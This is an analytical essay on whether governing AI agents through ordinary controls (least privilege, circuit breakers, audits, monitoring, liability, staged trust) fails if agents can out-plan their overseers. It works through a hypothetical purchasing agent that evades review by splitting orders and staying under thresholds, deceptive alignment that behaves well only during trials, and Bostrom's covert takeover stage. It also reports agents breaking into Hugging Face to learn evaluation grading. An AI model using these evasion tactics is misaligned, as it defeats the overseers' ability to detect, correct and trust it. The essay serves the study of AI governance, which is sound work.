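# Does governing AI agents by ordinary precedent depend on denying that they could out-plan us?

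## What it means to govern AI agents by ordinary precedent

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions. It sends messages, runs code or buys things, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. One proposal is to control such agents by ordinary precedent, meaning the access limits, licences, audits, liability, regulation and courts that societies have used to govern earlier technologies and organisations. These tools limit what a system can do and make someone answerable for it, whatever its aims. They differ from alignment, which is the attempt to make an AI system's aims match those of its developers or users.

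Suppose a furniture maker puts an agent in charge of buying timber, glue and screws. The agent has an account in the ordering system, a budget of $50,000 a month, and a supervisor, the purchasing manager, who must approve any order above $5,000. The account access, the budget and the approval rule are all permissions, meaning limits on what an agent can reach or do. The manager is the agent's overseer, a term that also covers the company, any public body responsible for the agent, and the tools they all use, including the software that flags odd invoices and any second AI system that helps the manager read the agent's logs.

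Suppose first that the agent is a worse planner than the manager. It is buying $9,000 of timber at a bulk price. To avoid waiting for approval, it splits the purchase, as junior buyers sometimes do, into two $4,500 orders with the same supplier on the same afternoon. The manager sees both orders in Friday's report, cancels one, and adds a rule that orders to the same supplier count together towards the approval limit.

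Now suppose the agent plans better than the manager. It has worked out which reports she reads and which she skims. It spreads the timber over four suppliers and three weeks, attaches a sound reason to each order, and waits until the last hour of the quarter to send the one request that needs her signature. No step breaks a rule. The budget still limits the agent, because the bank will refuse any spending above it, however clever the agent is. But the Friday review has more or less stopped working, because it relied on the manager recognising a manoeuvre. The arguments for ordinary precedent plainly cover the first agent, but it is much less clear that they cover this one.

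### The normal technology view

The best-known case for ordinary precedent is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. A year later, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treated the dispute over its thesis as the fundamental one in the field in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

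The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. Their point is that AI does not need a category of its own. The original essay presents the view of AI as normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. It prescribes treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and holds that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the prediction as the median outcome, not a certainty, and exclude military AI from it.

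The essay proposes controls that fall between leaving safety to the model's alignment and having a human approve every action, which it argues ends in rubber-stamping or in losing to a less careful competitor. These controls include audits, real-time monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, reversible actions, and "least privilege", which gives an actor only the access its task requires. Regulators and courts would supplement them. The essay cites steamboats, mines and meatpacking as industries in which competition eroded safety until regulation made companies bear the cost. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell, an online journal, summarizes the idea as "We can control it through normal order."

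Ordinary precedent includes two different kinds of experience. One is with regulating dangerous equipment such as boilers, which can explode but do not plan. The other is with regulating companies, which do plan, and some of which hide things from inspectors, but the people on both sides have roughly the same abilities. An agent that out-plans its overseers could scheme as a company can, but without that rough equality between the two sides.

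Narayanan and Kapoor have kept defending the view as agents have become more capable. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a summer of incidents. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan present their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

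The description, the prediction and the prescription need not all be right or all be wrong. For example, the prescription could still be good advice if the prediction failed. The question about out-planning is largely whether it would be.

### Strategic skill and power

Strategic capability is skill at reaching goals against opposition. It includes planning, predicting what others will do, persuading them, concealing things from them and coordinating with allies. An agent has strategic superiority if it would usually beat its overseers in a contest over an outcome when both sides start with equal resources and the overseers use all their tools.

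Both conditions in that definition matter. An agent may outwit a purchasing manager working alone but be caught every time by the same manager using good fraud-detection software, and only the second comparison counts. The condition of equal resources removes the advantage a company has simply because it owns the bank account. An agent can therefore have strategic superiority and still lose if its overseers hold enough of the resources.

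In that case the agent lacks power, meaning the ability to change the world. This depends on resources, access and other people's cooperation as well as on skill. *AI as Normal Technology* defines power similarly, as "the ability to modify one's environment", and treats power rather than intelligence as what is at stake. Its example is modern humans, who differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools.

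Examples of power without strategy are easy to find. Automated high-frequency trading seems to have played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. The trading programs had market access and speed, which were enough to do damage without a plan. A superb planner would have strategy without power if its account could only read the furniture maker's stock list.

### Bostrom's version of the worry

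*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the standard statement of the fear that a machine could out-plan everyone. Bostrom argues that humanity's fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, he defines superintelligence early on as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. A nearer threshold is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that learns, adapts, acts on its own and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does so faster and more cheaply.

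Bostrom's sixth chapter describes six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, lists them in *Superintelligence 8*. One is "strategizing", which is useful "for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition". The others are amplifying its own intelligence, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

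Bostrom's standard is far higher than strategic superiority requires. The furniture maker's agent could out-plan the manager, the company and its auditors without coming close to it. Ordinary controls could therefore begin to fail well before a superintelligence existed, or even if none ever did. But fooling one purchasing department would not show that an agent could take over anything else.

The takeover scenario in the same chapter has four stages. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The seed AI then becomes the main force behind its own progress, a process called recursive self-improvement, which in its full form requires no human involvement. Next, the system prepares covertly, making a long-term plan while pretending to be nice. Finally, it acts openly. The purchasing manager's problem arises in the covert stage, because a good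 enough planner would keep its monitors from seeing anything wrong until detection no longer mattered.

Bostrom also calls the position such a system would be trying to reach a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Because the term describes an actor's position rather than its skill, an actor of modest skill could have a decisive strategic advantage by owning the right weapon.

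History offers few clean examples of either. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Joshua Fox proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men defeated a state of millions. Others objected that imported disease and the seizure of leaders as hostages accounted for much of the Spaniards' success, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the rebels strengthen the comparison, because an AI could also advise one human faction against another and end up in charge.

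Fox's second example was the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945, which might have allowed the United States to dominate the world had it been willing to use them. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would also have survived the destruction of a few cities. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to. These forum comments do not settle the history, but they show how hard it is to find a victory explained by skill alone, rather than by weapons, germs or allies.

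The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that more intelligence must bring more power. Davis notes that brains grew much more in the long run-up to humanity than in the final step, without a comparable gain in physical power. Perhaps a supercomputer would be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, which gets by despite its much smaller brain. This is a good objection to arguments from intelligence in general. It has less force against strategic capability, which is by definition the skill of getting one's way against resistance. A large part of that skill is turning a little power into more, as Cortés did by finding allies in Mexico. Skill and power are different, but a defence that relies on that difference has to account for an agent that can use its skill to gain power.

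### "Super Intelligence" in US federal usage

Recent American documents use "Super Intelligence" in another sense, as a new name for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and federal agencies now have instructions to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order changes only the vocabulary. It borrows the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves the statutes alone, though it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language.

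That definition is very broad. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A spam filter would qualify. Giella found both "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the latter. Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to both labels, arguing that they distort law and policy. Because the definition is so broad, a federal success in governing "Super Intelligence" could be a success in governing spam filters, which would not be evidence about machines that out-plan people.

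### Three things "depends" could mean

The passage most important to this question is in the second part of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if we presume superintelligence, control brings to mind building a "galaxy brain" and then keeping it in a box, which they agree is terrifying. But if AI systems will not be "meaningfully more capable than humans acting with AI assistance", the problem becomes "much more tractable", especially if the fear of superhuman persuasion also proves unfounded.

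The comparison in that sentence is with an assisted human, and the assistant might be a copy of the model that needs watching. A manager with such a copy has the agent's skill as well as her own, so it is hard to see how she could be much weaker than the agent. That holds only if the copy gives her honest advice and she can tell good advice from bad. If either condition fails, she may lose to an agent no cleverer than her assistant.

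The sentence states what follows if AI systems stay within reach of assisted humans, but not what follows if they do not. Concluding that control must then fail, or that it would survive, requires a further premise. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the sentence, lean towards survival in their later 2025 guide. They say that their framework holds even if AI systems begin to improve themselves, because many of the limits on AI's power are "external to those systems".

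The claim that governing AI agents by ordinary precedent depends on denying their strategic superiority could mean several things. On the strongest reading, once agents out-plan their overseers, no arrangement of permissions, audits and penalties will control them. This claim is demanding because it must apply even to the most restrictive arrangements, such as one in which a purchasing agent may only suggest orders and the manager places them herself.

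On a weaker reading, the conclusion might still be true, but the reasons given would no longer support it. The Friday review caught the clumsy split order, but that gives the company almost no evidence about whether it would catch an agent that knows how the review works. Long experience with boilers and businesses could be similarly weak evidence about such an agent. Other reasons might support the conclusion, but someone would have to supply them.

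Or the denial might only make control easier. Without it, the company could still control the agent by cutting its budget, checking quotes by hand and delegating fewer decisions, but it would lose some of the benefit of using an agent. This is the mildest reading, though in practice it can move towards the strongest, because firms under competitive pressure may not adopt safe arrangements that lose too much of that benefit. Different controls may also depend on the denial in different ways. The bank's $50,000 payment limit seems to depend on it much less than the Friday review does.

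Defenders of ordinary precedent have three answers to the prospect that AI agents could out-plan us. The first is that it will not happen, because people who use AI will remain a match for AI. The second is that nobody needs to plan for it yet. The third is that it may well happen, but control can survive it if people keep power out of the agents' hands. *AI as Normal Technology* contains elements of all three. It calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", says "We do not know" what comes after the world it describes, and accepts that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely while looking for ways to stop them from turning into power. Only the first answer denies outright that agents could out-plan us. If the third is right, governing by ordinary precedent does not strictly require that denial.

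## What permissions, monitoring and penalties assume about an agent

The furniture maker's bank limit worked against a clever agent but the Friday review did not, though both are ordinary controls. *AI as Normal Technology* lists many more, mostly from computer security and safety engineering, and argues that they worked on traditional software and are "equally applicable to AI". Some require much more skill from the overseer than others.

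### Limits on what the agent can do

Under least privilege, the company works out what the agent needs in order to buy timber and permits only that. The agent can read the stock list, see suppliers' prices and place orders, but it can't open the payroll files or register new suppliers. Software blocks everything that isn't permitted. Nobody has to understand what the agent is trying to do when the software blocks an action, so this control takes the manager little day-to-day work.

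Writing the list of permissions is harder, because the writer has to foresee what an agent could do by combining several harmless rights. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about phishing. Scanning social media, identifying a company's employees and writing a persuasive email are each innocent tasks, but together they can make up an attack. They use the example to argue that a model cannot reliably refuse misuse, but it also applies to a list of permissions. The software that enforces the list must also have no flaw that the agent can exploit (some agents got past their limits in 2026), and administrators must not let the agent persuade them to grant it wider access.

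A circuit breaker halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Stock markets added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010. The furniture maker could similarly freeze the agent's account whenever a day's orders pass $10,000. The freeze needs no judgement and happens at machine speed, so the agent gains nothing by acting faster than the manager can think. But the company has to choose a measurement that will reflect the harm, and an agent that has worked out the threshold can stop at $9,900. The trading programs of 2010 were not trying to avoid a threshold in this way. A fail-safe, which puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, has a similar gap because an agent can carry out a bad plan without malfunctioning.

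Reversible actions help with mistakes that nobody foresaw. If every supplier accepts returns for 30 days, the manager can catch a bad order after it goes out, as long as she spots it in time and the return restores things as they were. Returning timber does that, but recalling a confidential price list that the agent has emailed to a competitor does not. If most actions are reversible, most of a clumsy agent's mistakes will be too, but an agent that plans well and has a bad goal would look for the actions that can't be reversed.

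### Audits and monitoring

An audit compares tests or records of a system against a standard to estimate how well the system meets its stated goals. The estimate is only good if the tests resemble later use, and they may not, even when the system cannot deceive anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. The test results were misleading even though the tool could not detect that it was being tested. An agent that can tell an audit from ordinary work could behave differently in each, and the auditors would see only its behavior during the audit.

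Monitoring compares a live record of what the agent does with a description of what it should be doing, and alerts a person when the two differ. It depends more than the other controls on the monitor's skill relative to the agent's, because the monitor has to distinguish harmful actions from sensible ones while the agent chooses how its actions look. The agent that spread its timber orders across four suppliers was trying to defeat this control.

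To make monitoring easier, the essay suggests having language models judge proposed actions, having agents pass uncertain decisions to people, and designing agents so that their activity is easier to read. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest hierarchies in which simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable but potentially unreliable ones. This is sensible when the stronger system's faults are errors, because a weaker system can catch mistakes in work it could not do itself, as a spellchecker does for a novelist. But the weaker system may miss something that the stronger one deliberately hides.

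### What a penalty has to reach

Liability makes someone pay for a harm. It requires evidence of who caused the harm and a party with something to lose, and it prevents harm only if that party expects to pay. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker observes that the law does not take obedience for granted, and he treats an offence as a choice that people make when it is worth their while. His approach lets us work out how much the agent's skill matters.

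Suppose a breach of the rules is worth G to an agent that gets away with it. Overseers detect the breach with probability p. If they do, the agent loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. The breach pays on average when

(1 − p)G > pF, which is the same as p < G/(G + F).

If an agent gains 10 from an undetected breach and loses 100 when caught, the penalty deters it only when the chance of being caught is above 10/110, or about 9%. At a 20% chance, the agent can expect to gain 8 and lose 20, so it is deterred. At 5%, it can expect to gain 9.5 and lose 5, so the breach is worth the risk. The rule, the court and the fine are the same in both cases, and the agent is caught less often in the second only because it is better at concealment.

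Overseers can respond by raising the penalty. In Becker's well-known analysis, severe punishment can substitute for frequent detection, which saves money on policing. With detection at 5%, a penalty above 190 would deter the agent again, and at 1% it would take a penalty above 990. So overseers can deter an agent that is a good deal cleverer than they are, as long as the penalty grows about as fast as detection falls and the agent actually feels it.

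Often the penalty does not fully reach the offender. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that this distorts behaviour. If the party in the example owns only 20, the effective penalty is 20 whatever the court awards. The threshold then rises to 33%, so a 20% chance of detection, which was more than enough before, no longer deters the party. If the penalty does not reach the agent at all, F is zero and the threshold is 100%. Every breach then has a positive expected gain unless detection is certain, because the agent can lose only what it gained.

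An AI agent could easily be in that position. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which most sanctioned agents later committed another crime. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The agents could read the sanctions, but a language-model agent acts from its prompt, which the sanctions did not change. A single agent committed most of the crimes, so the result may not hold for agents in general. But that agent did not need to outwit anyone, because the penalty did not matter to it. An agent that did care about penalties might escape them by copying itself and getting new credentials. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to a "phoenix company", which sheds its liabilities by starting again under a new name.

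The usual answer is to penalise people instead. Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. Among their examples of penalties that reached a company is the self-driving car firm Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results, and fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. On this approach, the penalty deters the company, which then restrains the agent, so nobody has to deter the agent itself. But the company can only use controls that exist. If no available monitoring can catch its agent misbehaving, a heavier fine will not improve the monitoring, though it may persuade the company not to use the agent or to give it much less to do.

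Someone also has to decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that designers, deployers and users could each cite the agent's autonomy to escape blame, and that a rule based on fault might reward an operator for failing to control its agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that the responsible person may be dead, abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. It concludes that the law will need the option of holding agents themselves accountable. To do that, courts would have to identify agents with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty could affect something the agent wants. If an agent had no such goal and no property to seize, victims could end up suing what *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls "assetless AI defendants".

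Compulsory insurance would fill part of the gap. The operator would pay for expected harm in advance through the premium. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof party has no reason to insure against debts it will never pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes a similar scheme, the "digital peculium", named after a fund in Roman law that capped an owner's liability. It would require the agent to carry registered capital or insurance. Either scheme would get victims some money, but detection would still be necessary because insurers set premiums partly from past losses, and an agent that hides its losses well will look cheap to insure.

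Even a solvent defendant pays only for harm that someone can trace to it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uncertainty about causes limits liability. They note that a transport crash is fairly easy to connect to a faulty product, whereas researchers still dispute what social media recommendation algorithms have done. An agent trying to avoid blame would prefer to cause harms that are similarly hard to trace.

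### Trust in stages

Permissions can change over time. After six months without problems, the furniture maker might raise the agent's approval limit from $5,000 to $20,000, and after a year let it negotiate contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on this practice. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

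Widening an agent's access as it passes trials works well for the literal-minded machine of older thought experiments, which would fail early and in plain view. It works much less well for an agent that behaves well because it is being tested. Suppose one agent in ten is untrustworthy, and that the untrustworthy ones misbehave in half of their trials. An agent with ten clean trials then has only about one chance in 9,000 of being untrustworthy. If the untrustworthy agents instead recognise every trial and behave perfectly in it, the chance stays at one in ten however many clean trials the agent completes, and the overseer widens its access without having learned anything about whether it is trustworthy.

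A deceptively aligned system appears to share its developers' aims during evaluation or early use, then acts harmfully once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They write that critics who expect superintelligence see this as a time bomb, because a superintelligent system would easily defeat any attempt to detect its deception. Narayanan and Kapoor instead consider deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on before and throughout deployment. They argue that advances in AI improve detection as well as deception, and that defenders can also examine the system's internals and use protections outside it, such as financial controls and safety regulation.

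Overseers can examine the inside of an AI system, which is a large advantage over a fraud investigator, who cannot look inside a suspect's head. If the examination worked well enough, they could catch an agent whose outward conduct was perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor say that its usefulness depends on the system's design and on how much people invest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. That is a big condition. They are right that AI helps both sides, but staged trust needs detection to keep up with deception, and improvement in both does not show that it will. Even if deception is an engineering problem, the engineers may not succeed against an agent that is better at the contest than they are.

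### What spy agencies do differently

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks ordinary computer security is the wrong model for such an agent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that control is an important part of a safety plan and might even work indefinitely if AI never advanced much. The group considers control most appropriate at an early stage, while AI is close to human level, when even a mediocre control system could buy time to find something better.

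To explain what changes later, the AI Futures Project quotes the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokes that everyone's adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, or not-Mossad. A good password and some care with email will probably stop not-Mossad, but nothing will stop Mossad. The Project argues that ordinary security can rely on some simplifying assumptions. Defenders know for certain that they can trust some allies, including tools such as spam filters. Their enemies will spend less on attacking them than a state would. Hackers may evade the law for a while, but they will never escape it completely or rewrite it. A hostile superintelligence would violate all of these assumptions.

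Spy agencies cannot make those assumptions, so they also vet their employees for loyalty. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that its own employees might be working for Russia. The AI Futures Project concludes that alignment has to be central, because it is better to avoid having Mossad as an enemy than to rely on encrypting one's web traffic.

The comparison with Mossad conflates skill with resources. In Mickens's joke, Mossad wins partly because it owns a drone and some uranium. A purchasing agent that can only read the stock list has no such resources, however well it plans. The comparison fits only once the agent has acquired resources of its own, which permissions are meant to prevent. Vetting also has the same weakness as staged trust, because a good enough spy passes the interview. Intelligence agencies therefore combine vetting with least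 privilege, restricting each officer to the secrets the job requires.

In discussing misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection to relying on the model's own judgement. To judge whether a request is harmful, the model would need a lot of information about the user and the situation, and supplying it would break the principle of least privilege. Training an agent to be trustworthy need not mean giving it more access, but trusting it to make safety decisions often would.

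The assumption that we know who our friends are probably matters most here, because ordinary controls have many parts that everyone trusts. One of them is the assistant that reads the manager's logs. If it shares the agent's developer and training, she cannot trust it the way she trusts her spam filter. An agent with the assistant's help could beat her without anything like a state's resources.

### Whether any control is independent of skill

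Formal verification, another item on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, proves that a piece of code meets its specification, and a correct proof holds however clever the code's author is. But a person still has to decide what to specify, and it is harder to write a precise specification for "Buy timber on fair terms" than for "Never pay out more than $50,000 a month."

Encryption is a better test, since governments and banks already depend on it against very able opponents. Public-key encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely slow to solve without a secret key. With the known methods, skill hardly helps an attacker, because even a brilliant one would need an impossible amount of computing time. But nobody has proved that there is no faster method. People trust these systems because many skilled attackers have tried to break them and failed, but a more skilled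 one might succeed.

In December 2026 researchers using AI gave a reason to revise it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so attackers had improved while the algorithms had stayed the same.

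The statement, however, does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. It says that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the flaws weaken the affected systems or break them completely. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

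The statement also does not describe an agent breaking out of anything. Researchers were testing what the models could do, and the companies have not said how much of the work the models did alone. The findings show that AI can help people discover flaws in mathematics that experts had trusted, but not that an agent has used, or could use, such a flaw against its overseers.

A separate discovery from the same week is easy to confuse with this one. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, produced with unreleased Claude models, for attacking the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) explains that the algorithm is faster in theory than any earlier method, but at the sizes in actual use it is far slower than known attacks, which are themselves far too slow to matter. A review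 group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. The group thought it reasonable to expect improvements, however, and Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards.

Both discoveries suggest that overseers need to be able to replace a mathematical barrier as well as build one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency's advice of 2 December stressed the ability to replace cryptography, because systems that organisations buy today may rely on it for years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

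Ordinary institutions coped fairly well after a confused start. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the companies told the government privately and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and that eight large technology firms backed the call to upgrade. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. The response worked because the people who first found the weaknesses wanted them fixed. An agent that found a weakness on its own and had a use for it would have no reason to report it.

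Some encryption can't be broken, however intelligent the attacker is. A one-time pad combines a message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Someone who intercepts the result can learn only the message's length. But people have to make the key, deliver it, keep it secret and avoid reusing it, and an agent could trick them into a mistake.

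## The argument that AI will not out-plan people who use AI

Monitoring, audits and staged trust all become less effective as an agent gets better at outwitting its overseers. Several writers think overseers need not worry about this. Some hold that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, some that it is impossible, and some that nobody knows how to build it.

These claims are hard to hold together, because if the word means nothing, it can't name something that is impossible or many inventions away. The claims would also fail in different ways. One workable definition would refute the charge of incoherence. The claim of impossibility needs a limit on ability, and that limit doesn't help overseers if it is far above their own ability. Even if the claim about know-how is true now, a good idea could make it false next year.

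Ordinary precedent also needs something slightly different from any of them, since an agent could defeat the Friday review without being superintelligent.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

The second part of *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest version of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor start with a popular kind of chart that ranks species on a single scale of intelligence to suggest how far AI could surpass us. They object that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on one scale.

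Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that biology does not determine what people can do, because people use tools and incorporate other intelligences into their own. A spreadsheet makes an accountant better at the job, and an AI system may make them better still. So AI has to outperform a person who also has AI, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is ahead of that person.

Chess looks like a counterexample because machines far outplay people, and a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but attribute it to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas of life. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

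Finally, many events are partly random, so even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong about them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "irreducible error" and think people are already close to the limit it sets in many areas.

The idea is easy to write down for forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the real chance of the event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

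q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and a pundit says 60%, the pundit's expected score is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22. A perfect forecaster's expected score would be 0.21, so even the best AI system can improve on the pundit's score by less than 5%.

On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Trained people are strong competition, especially when they work in teams with simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions need to be more precise, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for small human failings, such as forecasters' poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen) or persuaders'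 limited patience.

They stress self-interest because subjects in tests of AI persuasion often have little at stake. In one study they discuss, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Neither result is much evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

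Even if both predictions come true, they may not help the purchasing manager much. An agent seeking wider access has to persuade an administrator to grant it, which takes a few clicks. The company bears the risk, so the administrator isn't obviously acting against their own interest. The agent also only has to forecast which reports one manager will read on Friday, not who will win an election, and it may have two years of her habits in its logs.

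### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Garfinkel and colleagues, parodies the incoherence argument by offering seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The AI Futures Project calls the paper its favourite response to Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. It explains the joke by asking whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if we go by weight, and whether a person standing on a train is larger than the train. In practice we ignore such questions and say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

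The Project thinks some differences in intelligence are clear even when others are not. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart was due in a few years, it would be useful to say that something more intelligent was coming.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a concept with unclear boundaries is useless. It matters less to the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because they would willingly drop the word and talk about capabilities and power instead. The AI Futures Project itself isn't sure how much the dispute matters.

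The comparison to a person standing on a train is a stronger objection. She reaches higher than the train whether it is a toy or an express, so her height advantage is no evidence of the train's size. Similarly, a person who can always choose to follow an AI system's advice should do at least as well as the system would alone, even if it were vastly more intelligent than she is and she contributed nothing, as in chess. So the fact that people can use AI does not show that AI's abilities will stay close to those of people without it.

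In a later keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes a "race" between people augmented by AI and AI systems acting alone. Narayanan thinks people can win it and be the superintelligences of the future, but allows that this might become impossible in some distant future. If there is a race, it makes sense to ask who is ahead, and people could lose. This position is more modest and more defensible than the one in the original essay.

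Strategic superiority avoids most of the problems with intelligence scales because it is defined by who usually wins, which requires no ranking of species or theory of intelligence. Chess ratings similarly depend on who beats whom and require no definition of chess intelligence.

The definition leaves some problems unresolved. Results may not form a single order, since one agent could beat the manager, who beats a second agent, which beats the first. An agent might also be excellent at disguising purchases but bad at persuading an administrator, so we have to specify the contest. The definition should count only tools that the overseers really have and can trust. If their tools always included a loyal copy of the agent, superiority would be almost impossible by definition, because the overseers would have the agent's abilities as well as their own. These are problems of measurement, and they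 don't make the idea incoherent. Whether agents will become superior in this sense is an ordinary prediction, which evidence can count for or against.

### Where the limit lies

Everyone in this dispute agrees that some things are unpredictable. Narayanan's example in the keynote is the weather, where chaos makes a precise forecast a year ahead practically impossible. Narayanan holds that a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people already do them about as well as possible.

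The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the human level. It compares the argument to concluding that the speed of light must be 25 miles per hour because the fastest human runs at that speed. It also doubts that there is a single human level, because the most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million. Someone looking for the ceiling in forecasting would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual "superforecasters" (people with exceptional forecasting records) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Evolution also did not select humans for the best possible forecasting accuracy.

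So the best performance to date is poor evidence of the best possible one, but this doesn't tell us how much room for improvement is left. The Project concedes that forecasting may have little, which makes it a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor. The history of forecasting also partly supports them. Forecasts improved because people got better at finding talent, pooling judgements and using software, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor say human ability grows.

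The formula for the Brier score also assumes that each event has a "real chance", which depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who reads every local poll overnight might learn that the candidate with a 70% chance has a 95% chance, and the supposedly irreducible term would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. Some of the error that people can't remove may come from things they haven't had time to read. Similarly, chaos rules out a precise weather forecast for a day next year, but that doesn't show that next week's forecast can't be improved.

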